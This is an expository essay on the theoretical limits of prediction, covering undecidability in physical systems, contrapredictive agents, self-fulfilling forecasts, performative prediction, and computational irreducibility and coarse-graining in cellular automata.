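These theorems are about programs, but some physical systems can also carry out computations. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that in theory a single moving particle can do this. Moore started with a chaotic system much like the doubling map, which moves all the digits of a number one place to the left at every step. In his version, the digits extend endlessly in both directions from a central point. Those to the right give one coordinate of a position in a square, and those to the left give the other.

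Moore then changed the rule. At each step, his system reads a few digits around the point, replaces them, and shifts the whole sequence left or right by an amount that depends on the digits it read. In one of his examples, 1.10 becomes 0.11 and the whole sequence moves one place to the left. This leaves the sequence …0001.1000… unchanged, so a system that starts at that position stays there. From other starting positions, it moves irregularly.

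A rule of this kind can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The digits far from the point represent the tape, and the digits next to it record the head's internal state and the symbol it is reading. The machine halts exactly when the position enters a particular region of the square.

Moore used mirrors to turn the rule into a physical system. A particle passes upwards through a flat surface, and the place where it crosses gives the digits. Pairs of parabolic mirrors stretch or squeeze the particle's possible paths, which shifts the digits, and other mirrors send the particle back to cross the surface again. The design needs only a finite number of mirrors, but no algorithm can determine, for every exactly specified starting position, whether the particle will ever cross the surface inside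 the halting region.

Besides differing from chaos in the role of measurement, undecidability can affect a system's general direction, which chaos usually leaves unchanged. In Moore's system, someone who knows the exact starting state can work out any individual step by following the particle that far, but no algorithm can compute the long-run averages in general. Neighbouring paths in Moore's examples also typically separate more slowly than exponentially, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system is chaotic.

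Other researchers have since found undecidable questions in more realistic theories. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes several of them. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can tell for every quantum material whether it has a spectral gap, a minimum energy needed to raise the material from its lowest energy state. In 2021 Eva Miranda and colleagues designed a fluid flow in which no algorithm can decide whether a floating object will ever reach a certain region. Both proofs encode a Turing machine in the system, as Moore's did.

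### From "no general method" to "this system"

Undecidability applies only to infinite collections of questions, so none of these results identifies a particular system whose future nobody can predict. Whether one program halts on one input has a single correct answer. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" therefore answers the question correctly, even if nobody knows which.

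Tabatabaei Ghomi uses this point to limit what follows from the halting problem. The problem's undecidability means that no single algorithm can predict every process from every starting state, but a scientist usually wants to predict one kind of process, and many methods may each cover a large class of cases. Cubitt's theorem, for example, does not stop a physicist from calculating the spectral gap of a particular material. Engineers can likewise prove that a particular program always stops, often because they wrote it with that in mind.

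However, no finite list of methods can determine whether every program halts. If each method gave only correct answers and every program were covered by at least one method, running them all side by side would solve the halting problem. The same reasoning applies to mathematical proof. Suppose a set of axioms proved only true statements and could prove that a program runs forever whenever it does. Someone could then decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, because eventually either the program would stop or the search would find a proof that it never does. So for any set of axioms that proves only true statements, some program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove that it does. Stronger axioms might prove it for that program, but they would fail for others.

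To show how hard a single case can be, Moore described a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. When he wrote this in 1990, nobody had proved or disproved the theorem, so nobody knew whether the machine would halt. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, so mathematicians now know that the machine runs forever.

One can also object on physical grounds that Turing machines have endless tapes, while real machines have finite memory. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90. Within that many steps, it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. Running it for 2^300 steps would therefore show whether it halts. This argument doesn't apply to Moore's particle, but only because the particle's starting position has infinitely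 many meaningful digits, which no experimenter could set or measure.

The halting question is decidable for a machine with finite memory, but checking every state is useless in practice even for a machine with 300 bits of memory, which is less than 40 bytes. Such a machine has about 10^90 possible states, while a computer that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps. Answering the question would require finding a pattern in what the machine does.

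A version of Turing's argument also applies when the number of steps is limited. Suppose a short program could predict, in at most half a trillion steps, whether any given program stops within a trillion steps. Another program could then run this predictor on itself and do the opposite, running past a trillion steps if the prediction is that it will stop in time, and stopping right away if not. The prediction would be wrong, so no predictor that works for every program can always be much faster than running the program.

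Researchers disagree about how much undecidability matters outside mathematics. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that the undecidability results are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Others reply that physics depends on infinite models. Oceanographers, for example, treat the sea as a continuous fluid because nobody can track its molecules. That is a good reason to trust the infinite model for next week's currents, but such models are least reliable over unlimited time or at unlimited detail, which are the conditions undecidability concerns. For a forecast for a fixed date, the amount of computation is the more relevant limit.

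### An attempt to join undecidability and chaos

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) tries to combine the limits on reasoning and prediction into one. Ganguly imagines an artificial agent that reasons by fixed formal rules and predicts its surroundings with finite precision. Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the agent's reasoning, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor disproved. The Lyapunov exponent limits its predictions. Ganguly's main claim is that such an agent cannot compute its own forecast horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

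The argument is a proof sketch. To find its horizon, the agent would have to check, for every time *t*, whether its forecast from every starting state stays within some tolerance. Ganguly compares this to the halting problem, because the agent may not be able to tell whether its errors will ever exceed the tolerance.

But chaos removes this difficulty. The paper assumes that errors grow at least exponentially, so they must exceed any small tolerance after a finite time. An agent that knows the rule of its environment can therefore check one step ahead, then two, then three, and the search is bound to end. For the doubling map, the horizon formula gives the answer directly.

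Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, under which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This doesn't imply that the system cannot prove a particular claim about a forecast's accuracy. Ganguly suggests that the two limits may explain why language models drift off course in long chains of reasoning, but calls this interpretation "illustrative rather than empirical". Moore's system better illustrates how the two subjects are connected, and its undecidability doesn't depend on exponential error growth.

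### Predictions that the predicted person can learn

Like the program D in Turing's proof, a person can find out what others expect of him and do something else. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, called someone who does this a "contrapredictive". A contrapredictive cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about the difference between his best and worst options. If he has two options, choosing at random would leave the predictor with a one-in-two chance of being right. He can do better if he knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies, because he can then infer the prediction and do something else.

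Suppose the predictor's information implies that the contrapredictive will turn left. He has the same information, so he can draw the same conclusion, and he turns right to falsify it. The information then implied something false, so information that is all true cannot imply any particular choice. Scriven argued that keeping the prediction secret does not help, because the contrapredictive can reconstruct it. He added that a computer could do the same, and concluded that determinism, if true, does not guarantee predictability.

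The argument's weak point is its assumption about computing time. The contrapredictive has to finish reconstructing the prediction before he acts, and the predictor has to finish working out what the contrapredictive will do, including how he reconstructs the prediction. If each must simulate the other in full, neither ever finishes. If either is faster or has more time, that one succeeds. A secret prediction may therefore fail only because the predictor has too little computing power, which can be remedied.

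More computing power does not help when the predictor has to announce the prediction. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a device that acts against any prediction revealed to it. One example is a lamp that turns on when a screen displays "off" and off when the screen displays "on". Laplace's demon could know what the lamp will do after each message, but neither message would be true. The demon can make a correct prediction only if it keeps the prediction to itself or tells someone who has no influence on the lamp.

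Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, hold that determinism implies predictability in principle only for an observer outside the universe, because predictions made inside it are themselves events with effects. These effects can matter even when the prediction is about a physical object. Scriven pointed out that a prediction of a comet's return might provoke a successful effort to destroy it.

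An outsider can also predict much of what a contrarian does. Someone who knows that the lamp is contrary and can see the screen can predict the lamp perfectly. If a contrary person has ten options and the predictor names one, an outsider can predict that he will choose one of the other nine, but has little basis for predicting which one.

### Popper on self-prediction and new knowledge

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine could not predict all of its own future states, even if classical physics were true. It would need a complete description of its present state, but receiving the description would change that state and make the description out of date. Calculating a prediction would also take time, so the machine would finish some predictions only after the event.

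Some self-predictions still succeed. Programmers have written programs that print their own complete text, and a program that prints "this program will now stop" and then stops has predicted itself correctly. People do the same when they make an appointment and keep it. Popper's argument rules out only complete self-prediction, just as the halting problem rules out only a predictor that works for every program.

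In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. The premise that future knowledge is unpredictable is most convincing for the content of a discovery. Someone who could state next century's theory of gravity in full, with the reasons for believing it, would already have discovered it.

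The argument is less convincing when applied to other aspects of discoveries. A forecaster may predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution, or predict a discovery's effects without knowing how it works. An observer who already had the knowledge could also predict that others would find it. The argument therefore supports a limit on predicting specific outcomes that depend on the content of new ideas, but it does not rule out forecasts of the general direction.

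### Public forecasts that come true

Economists worried about a less extreme version of Scriven's problem. If a forecast of high wheat prices leads farmers to plant more wheat, prices may fall and make the forecast wrong. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year.

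Suppose that people are less likely to vote when they expect many others to vote. Let *p* be the publicly forecast turnout, as a fraction, and suppose that the actual turnout is

$$R(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p$$

A forecast of 60% would produce a turnout of 50%, and a forecast of 50% would produce 55%. But a forecaster can look for a number that comes true once people have reacted to it, which is a *fixed point* of *R*:

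$$p = 0.8 - 0.5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{0.8}{1.5} \approx 0.533$$

If the forecaster announces 53.3%, the turnout is 53.3%.

Such a number exists whenever turnout responds continuously to the forecast, so that a small change in the forecast never makes turnout jump. Turnout cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0% to 100%. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

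The condition fails if everyone votes when forecast turnout is 50% or less and nobody votes when it is higher. No announced forecast then comes true. Scriven argued that real elections may contain smaller jumps of this kind. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 4% of voters abandon her as soon as a forecast shows her winning. She then gets 48% if the forecast is above 50% and 52% otherwise, so no announced forecast of her share comes true.

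Even when a fixed point exists, finding it requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how many people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In the turnout example, suppose only half the voters believe the forecast and the other half turn out at 60% regardless. The fixed point moves to 56%. A forecaster who assumes everyone believes the forecast will announce 53.3%, and turnout will be 56.7%.

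Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

There can also be more than one fixed point. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to. If everyone believes the forecaster, either a forecast of a run or a forecast of calm could come true. Palacio-Vera found that when people copy what they expect others to do, a correct public forecast may be possible even where a correct private one is not. The forecaster then succeeds partly by choosing the outcome.

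### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem since 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change what is being predicted. For example, a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan may change how applicants behave. A spam filter leads spammers to rewrite their messages. The model's new inputs then differ from the data it was trained on.

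The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, release it, and repeat. If this process settles, it reaches a *performatively stable* model, which is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. This is a fixed point, like the 53.3% forecast. A stable model is not necessarily *performatively optimal*, which means having the lowest error when every model is tested on the data its own use would produce.

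Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly people react to the model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, summarise this with a number ρ = *L*β/α. *L* measures how much the data shift when the model changes, and β and α describe how the model's error depends on the data and on its parameters. Earlier work had shown that retraining always converges when ρ is below 1.

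In the turnout example, retraining means announcing the last observed turnout as the next forecast, and ρ is the steepness of the reaction, 0.5. Forecasts starting from 60% go to 50%, 55%, 52.5% and 53.75%, and the error halves each time. If the reaction were *R*(*p*) = 1.3 − 1.5*p*, cut off at 0 and 1, ρ would be 1.5. The fixed point would be 52%, but forecasts starting from 60% would go to 40%, 70%, 25% and 92.5%, and would eventually alternate between 0% and 100%.

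A forecaster could still find the 52% by trying a value and moving up or down according to the result, but with many parameters it may not be clear which way to move. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game. Most computer scientists think no efficient algorithm exists for such problems, so although the stable model exists, in the worst cases people may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. As with the halting problem, the result is about a general method, and particular cases may be easy.

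A forecaster can get around the contrarian by choosing the forecast partly at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) defines stability for mixtures of models as well as for single models. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that randomised forecasts can be calibrated to any desired accuracy. Roughly, this means that events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The proof holds however people react to the forecast, even if their reactions jump suddenly, as long as the pattern of reaction stays the same and the forecast changes only the outcome, not the information it was based on.

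Perdomo's method makes a long series of forecasts, each chosen to offset errors in earlier ones. For each new case, it then picks at random one of the forecasting rules it used in that series. After *n* rounds, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. The forecaster doesn't need to know the reaction function in advance, which answers part of Palacio-Vera's objection.

But calibration does not make these forecasts informative. Perdomo gives an example in which an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is right. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it makes the average forecast match the average outcome, but the Brier score is about 0.5, no better than that of always forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Announcing 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and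 give a better score of 0.02.

The all-or-nothing voters show the same weakness more clearly. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and 50.1% will be right on average, since everyone votes half the time and nobody votes the other half. But checking the two forecasts separately would show that everyone votes after a forecast of 50% and nobody votes after a forecast of 50.1%. Perdomo's guarantee allows this because it covers only tests that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

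Accuracy may also be the wrong aim. Perdomo mentions schools where counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances of finishing school fall below a threshold. If a model predicts that a student will drop out and the extra help prevents this, the school gets the result it wanted even though the prediction was wrong.

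## Computational irreducibility and coarse-graining

A forecaster who knows a system's exact rule and starting state may still have to work through the first 999,999 steps to learn what happens at step one million. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such a process *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no shortcut gives the result with much less work than going through the steps. He thinks most complex-looking behaviour in nature is irreducible. Much of his evidence comes from cellular automata, which are simple enough to run by hand on squared paper.

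### Cellular automata

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of black and white cells that update together at each step. A cell's new colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. People usually draw each new row below the last, so the picture shows the automaton's history.

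If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the eight new colours form a binary number, which is the rule's name. Rule 30, for example, is 00011110 in binary.

| Three old cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
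| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by how their pictures look. Class 1 rules, such as rule 128, settle into a uniform state, and class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as 30 and 146, produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as 110, produce small structures that move across a regular background and collide. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement. For example, Tabatabaei Ghomi puts rule 90 in class 3, but it produces a regular nested triangle when started from a single black cell.

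Rule 90 also has a shortcut. A new cell is black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Two steps of the rule give the same result as applying it once to the cells two places away on either side. Four steps correspond to the cells four places away, and so on for every power of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six of these jumps replace 1,000 steps.

Nobody knows a comparable trick for rule 30. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* reports nested patterns on the right-hand side of the rule's picture but no structure in the picture as a whole, and calls the rule "almost certainly" irreducible.

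### What Wolfram conjectured and what Cook proved

According to Wolfram, predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He considers this a more fundamental problem than chaos, because knowing the exact starting state does not remove it.

A forecaster can, however, go through the same steps more quickly, because irreducibility limits only how far the number of steps can be reduced. A laptop can compute a thousand rows of rule 30 before a person with a pencil has finished ten. Of the three possible remedies for ignorance, which are better theory, better data and more computing power, irreducibility rules out the first, and the second does not help a forecaster who already has all the data. More computing power still helps, so irreducibility alone does not make a system structurally unpredictable. It is a lasting obstacle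 only where no computer can run the steps faster than the system does.

Wolfram believes irreducibility is common because of what he calls the *principle of computational equivalence*. It holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other system's. He argues that a predictor must perform more sophisticated computations than a system does to work out what the system will do faster than the system does it, so if the principle is true, nothing can systematically do this for most complex systems.

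The argument is strongest for *universal* systems, which can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting state. Wolfram points out that a machine that always outran a universal system would have to outrun itself. His reasoning is close to the time-limited version of Turing's argument. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a more careful version, showing that no redesign can make a universal machine more than slightly faster on every program it might run.

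Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that rule 110 is universal. His proof implies that some starting rows make rule 110 hard to predict, but it doesn't imply that a single black cell or a typical random row does. The irreducibility of rule 30 is only a conjecture, as is the principle of computational equivalence. Wolfram concedes that proving many more systems universal would not fully establish the principle.

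Wolfram also found a system that looks complex but has a shortcut. It is a cellular automaton with ten colours, one for each decimal digit, whose successive rows are the powers of 2. Doubling a decimal number is a local rule, because each new digit depends only on the old digit and on whether the digit to its right is 5 or more. The rows have no obvious pattern, but starting from 2, nine squarings and five doublings give 2^1000, while the automaton takes 999 steps. Wolfram strongly suspects that such systems are very rare. They still show that a complicated pattern is weak evidence of irreducibility, since people who don't know what the digits mean may miss the shortcut.

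### A formal definition

Wolfram's phrase "almost as many steps" is unclear about what counts as a step and how many steps a predictor may save. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to make it precise. They allow a predictor to pass through stand-ins for the automaton's rows. Requiring every predictor to pass through the exact rows would be too strict, because a program could compute all the rows with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end, without having found a real shortcut.

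On their definition, an automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row *n*, for every *n*, has to produce stand-ins for all the earlier rows in order. One fixed conversion program must be able to turn each stand-in into the true row, and the conversion must be quick:

$$\frac{F(n)}{T(n)/n}\to 0$$

Here *F*(*n*) is the time needed to convert the stand-in for row *n*, and *T*(*n*) is the time the most efficient step-by-step simulation takes to reach that row. The ratio of the conversion time to the average time for one simulated step must therefore approach zero as *n* grows.

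Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program for an irreducible automaton can run faster than the most efficient simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program for such an automaton has to produce the stand-ins. Adding the conversions would turn it into a step-by-step simulation and add almost no running time. No simulation is faster than the most efficient one, so the original program can't be much faster either.

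Irreducibility in this sense, like undecidability, applies only to an infinite series of questions, because for any single row *n*, a program that prints that row is a trivial shortcut.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process meets their definition. Their candidates include rules 30 and 110 and the powers of 2 written in decimal. Wolfram had given the powers of 2 as an example of a process with a shortcut, and he seems to be right. Writing out every power up to the *n*th takes work that grows roughly as *n*², while computing the *n*th directly, by repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method, takes work that grows only slightly faster than *n*. By Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem, the powers of 2 are therefore not irreducible.

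Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later refined the definition. Gorard (2018), in *The Slowdown Theorem*, claims to prove that a physical system is irreducible, but the system is a specially constructed Turing machine that consults an experiment in which a particle bounces off a sharp wedge. The result does not change what is known about rule 30.

### Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiment

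Most forecasters don't need to know the colour of every cell. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether coarse-graining could make complicated automata predictable in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They gave a longer account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

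They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single coarse cell, whose colour depended on the pattern in the block. They then looked for a new rule that the coarse cells would obey exactly. If *f* is the original rule, *P* the replacement of blocks by coarse cells, and *g* the new rule, the condition is

$$P\big(f^{N}(a)\big)=g\big(P(a)\big)\quad\text{for every starting row } a$$

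Running the automaton for *N* steps and then coarse-graining must give the same result as coarse-graining first and then running the new rule for one step. A forecaster who has such a rule can coarse-grain the starting row and work only with the coarse cells from then on.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every way to sort the patterns in blocks of up to four cells into black and white. There are 254 ways for a block of three cells and 65,534 for a block of four, not counting the two that make everything the same colour. They also searched some larger blocks and allowed coarse cells to have more than two colours. In total they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white exchanged.

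Rule 146, which looks random, is an example. If we divide its row into blocks of three cells and count a block as black only if all three cells are black, the blocks obey rule 128, one of the simplest rules. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step.

One can check this by hand. Under rule 146, a new cell is black only if the three cells above it were 111, 100 or 001. Suppose three adjacent cells in the new row are black, and call the five cells above them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. The triples *abc*, *bcd* and *cde* must then each be 111, 100 or 001.

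1. If *bcd* were 100, *abc* would end in 10, and no triple on the list does.
2. If *bcd* were 001, *cde* would begin with 01, and no triple on the list does.
3. So *bcd* is 111. Then *abc* ends in 11, which makes *a* black, and *cde* begins with 11, which makes *e* black.

Three adjacent black cells therefore need five in the row before, those five need seven in the row before that, and the seven need nine. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells always produce seven, then five, then three. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start, which is rule 128.

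A class 3 rule thus has an exact class 1 description. With it, one can predict that a black stretch of 301 cells will lose one cell from each end at every step, leaving a single cell after 150 steps, regardless of the random-looking pattern around it.

### What the coarse description leaves out

The prediction for rule 146 is less informative than it sounds. If each starting cell is black or white at random, the probability that a block is black is only 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. The coarse picture soon turns almost entirely white, but the fine picture still looks random. A white coarse cell rules out only one of the eight possible patterns in its block.

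Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that coarse-graining can discard. Some details have no effect on the automaton's long-run behaviour. In rule 146, for example, there are two pairs of six-cell blocks whose differences soon disappear. A forecaster can merge each pair, which reduces the number of block patterns from 64 to 62, but the coarse automaton is still as complex as the original. Other details do affect long-run behaviour, and changing one may alter the fine-grained pattern without limit, although the coarse pattern stays the same. A complex rule can become a simple one only if coarse-graining discards details of this second kind, as it does when rule 146 becomes rule 128.

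Rule 110 should be the best test, because it is the only one of these rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be universal, and they treat universality as sufficient for irreducibility. They reduced it to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. This works because the pattern 01010 can appear only in rule 110's starting row. If a coarse cell is black when its block of five cells is 01010 and white otherwise, every coarse cell is white from the first coarse step onwards. The prediction is correct for all time, but it covers only the absence of one pattern, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

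The count of 240 includes reductions like this one. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) lists more than thirty rules, including rule 110, that reduce to rule 0 and to its counterpart, rule 255, which turns every cell black.

To find a better example, Israeli and Goldenfeld turned to a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. With a suitable choice for the parts of its rule that the design leaves open, the automaton has an exact coarse description with four colours, in which nothing ever changes. This description includes only three kinds of persistent structure. A forecaster can use it to predict where those structures will be, which is more than the reduction of rule 110 offers, but it shows none of the computation that makes the automaton universal.

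### Why rule 30 resists

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that limited computing power was why they failed to coarse-grain 16 of the rules. The 2020 study searched every block size up to seven and found no coarse description for any of the 16. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 include rule 154 and its variants, which belong to class 2.

Part of the explanation is that these rules do not permit the trivial kind of reduction. Under rule 30, a new cell takes the old colour of its left neighbour, but flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. For any pattern of *k* cells in the new row, the colours of the two rightmost of the *k* + 2 cells above it therefore determine the rest, working from right to left. Those two cells can be coloured in four ways, so every pattern has exactly four possible predecessors. Rule 30 never loses a pattern, whereas rule 110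 loses 01010, so rule 30 cannot reduce to rule 0 with blocks of any size. The other 15 rules have the same property, in some cases with left and right exchanged.

The same fact makes rule 30's averages easy to predict. If the starting row is random, each pattern of *k* cells appears in any given place with a probability of 4/2^(*k*+2), or 1/2^*k*, at every later step. On average, half the cells will be black and a quarter of adjacent pairs will both be black. The general direction is known exactly without any simulation, even though every search for a coarse description of rule 30 has failed. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition requires an exact rule that works for every starting row, but a forecaster who only wants averages can often do without one.

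### Does irreducibility rule out useful forecasts?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility, under any definition, rules out prediction only if it must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. If irreducibility is understood as a form of the halting problem, no single method can predict all cases, but many particular cases remain predictable.

He makes the point about time with algorithms that count bacteria. A colony starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides in two each generation, and none die. Algorithm A adds one for each bacterium present, so after *n* generations it has done

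$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{n-1}=2^n-1$$

additions. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, which takes *n* operations. Algorithm C computes 2^*n* directly by repeated squaring, in a number of steps roughly proportional to the logarithm of *n*, and skips most of the generations.

Suppose that A and B were the only possible methods. B would then be irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, because no method is more efficient and A passes through the same totals. Now take B′, a more wasteful version of B. Computer scientists compare algorithms by their *time complexity*, which describes how the number of operations grows with *n* and ignores constant multiples. B and B′ have the same time complexity, but B always finishes first and can therefore predict what B′ will output. If B′ used 100 operations per generation, even A, whose time complexity is far worse, would be faster than B′ for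 up to nine generations, where A needs 511 operations and B′ needs 900. For ten generations, A needs 1,023 and B′ needs 1,000.

The formal definition of irreducibility ignores constant factors for every process, efficient or not. This answers a possible objection that B′ is just badly written and that nature may not be wasteful. Zwirn and Delahaye cite a standard theorem that any Turing machine can be redesigned to run faster by any fixed factor, such as a thousand, apart from a number of steps equal to the length of the input. Their definition rules out only a predictor whose advantage over the system keeps growing, which forecasters rarely need. A weather model that simulates a day of weather in one minute is useful even if it skips no steps.

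Tabatabaei Ghomi's point about precision uses another definition of irreducibility, under which a process is irreducible if predicting it is *NP-hard*, meaning that no efficient method of solving the problem exactly is known. The standard example is finding the shortest route that visits each of a number of towns once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10^62 centuries for 100 towns, but this assumes that the demon tries every route. Modern programs routinely find the shortest route through 100 particular towns in seconds, which is possible because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Tabatabaei Ghomi's point is that even when an exact answer is out of reach, a fast method may still find a route that is nearly as short.

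Tabatabaei Ghomi also relies on coarse-graining, but he overstates its power when he claims that irreducibility always disappears in a coarse-grained view. His example, the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, predicts almost nothing, and rule 30 has no known coarse description. Some questions also have no approximate answer. For example, if rule 30 starts from a random row, averages give only a 50% chance that a particular cell will be black at step one million. His argument shows that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability, but it cannot show that a good enough forecast exists in any given case.

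### Irreducibility and emergence

Philosophers have used irreducibility to define *emergence*, in which a whole system has features that look new and unpredictable even to someone who knows all about its parts. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Mark Bedau's term for features that nobody can derive except by simulation is *weakly emergent*. Compare a pendulum with a pinball machine. The position of an ideal pendulum at any time *t* is

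$$x(t)=A\cos(\omega t)$$

where *A* is the size of the swing and ω sets its speed. Nobody has to trace the earlier swings. No such formula exists for a pinball, whose position someone can find only by following its collisions. The formula for the pendulum was also unavailable until people invented trigonometry, so the lack of one for the pinball might be temporary. Bedau uses irreducibility to exclude this possibility, which would make emergence a fact about the system and not a sign of human ignorance.

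Philippe Huneman adds that the interesting cases also have stable regularities at a higher level. On his account, a coarse-grained description of the whole is reducible even though the parts are not, which explains how unpredictable details can produce predictable patterns.

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that both philosophers face a dilemma. If "predictable" means perfectly predictable, no physical system is predictable, and everything counts as emergent, even a pendulum. If it means predictable well enough for science, irreducibility no longer guarantees that emergent features are unpredictable. Bedau's later work specifies that only an *accurate and complete* derivation requires simulation, but Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this just accepts the first option. Bedau has also suggested that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by how much simulation a feature requires,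 and found that the amount depends on the formal language and on how one counts steps.

The first half of the dilemma seems too quick. Friction and measurement errors, not the lack of a shortcut, make forecasts of a real pendulum imperfect. Cellular automata have no such errors, so perfect prediction is a reasonable standard for them. Six jumps give row 1,000 of rule 90 exactly. If rule 30 allows nothing similar, the difference between the two rules does not depend on what anyone knows. Bedau could therefore keep his distinction for exact rules if someone proves at least one of them irreducible. But the distinction would not show how good an approximate prediction could be, and Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection still holds on that question.

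### Must a useful coarse description exist?

Israeli and Goldenfeld think that almost every cellular automaton has an exact coarse description if the blocks of cells are large enough. With blocks of two cells, they reduced about a third of the 256 elementary rules to a two-colour rule. A block of two has four possible patterns, so this amounts to simplifying a four-colour automaton. When they tried to simplify randomly chosen four-colour automata in the same way, they succeeded with only about one in 16 million.

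Their explanation is that the rule for large blocks contains no more information than the original rule. Its table of results is enormous, but a short program can generate the whole table by running the original rule, so the table must be full of regularities that coarse-graining can use. In numerical tests on thousands of random rules, the share they could coarse-grain approached 100% as the tables became more regular. They have no proof, and some of these results include trivial reductions in which one pattern never returns. When they excluded many of those by requiring each coarse colour to stand for half of the possible states, the share still approached 100%.

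Even when a coarse-grained description of a system exists, it may not answer the question somebody asks. For example, one can add a new colour, red, to a universal automaton, so that red appears when the program it is running halts and then spreads to the neighbouring cells at every step. Whether the picture ends up red is a very coarse question, but a method that answered it for every starting row would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. A tiny event determines the large-scale result here, so ignoring small details removes the information a forecaster needs.

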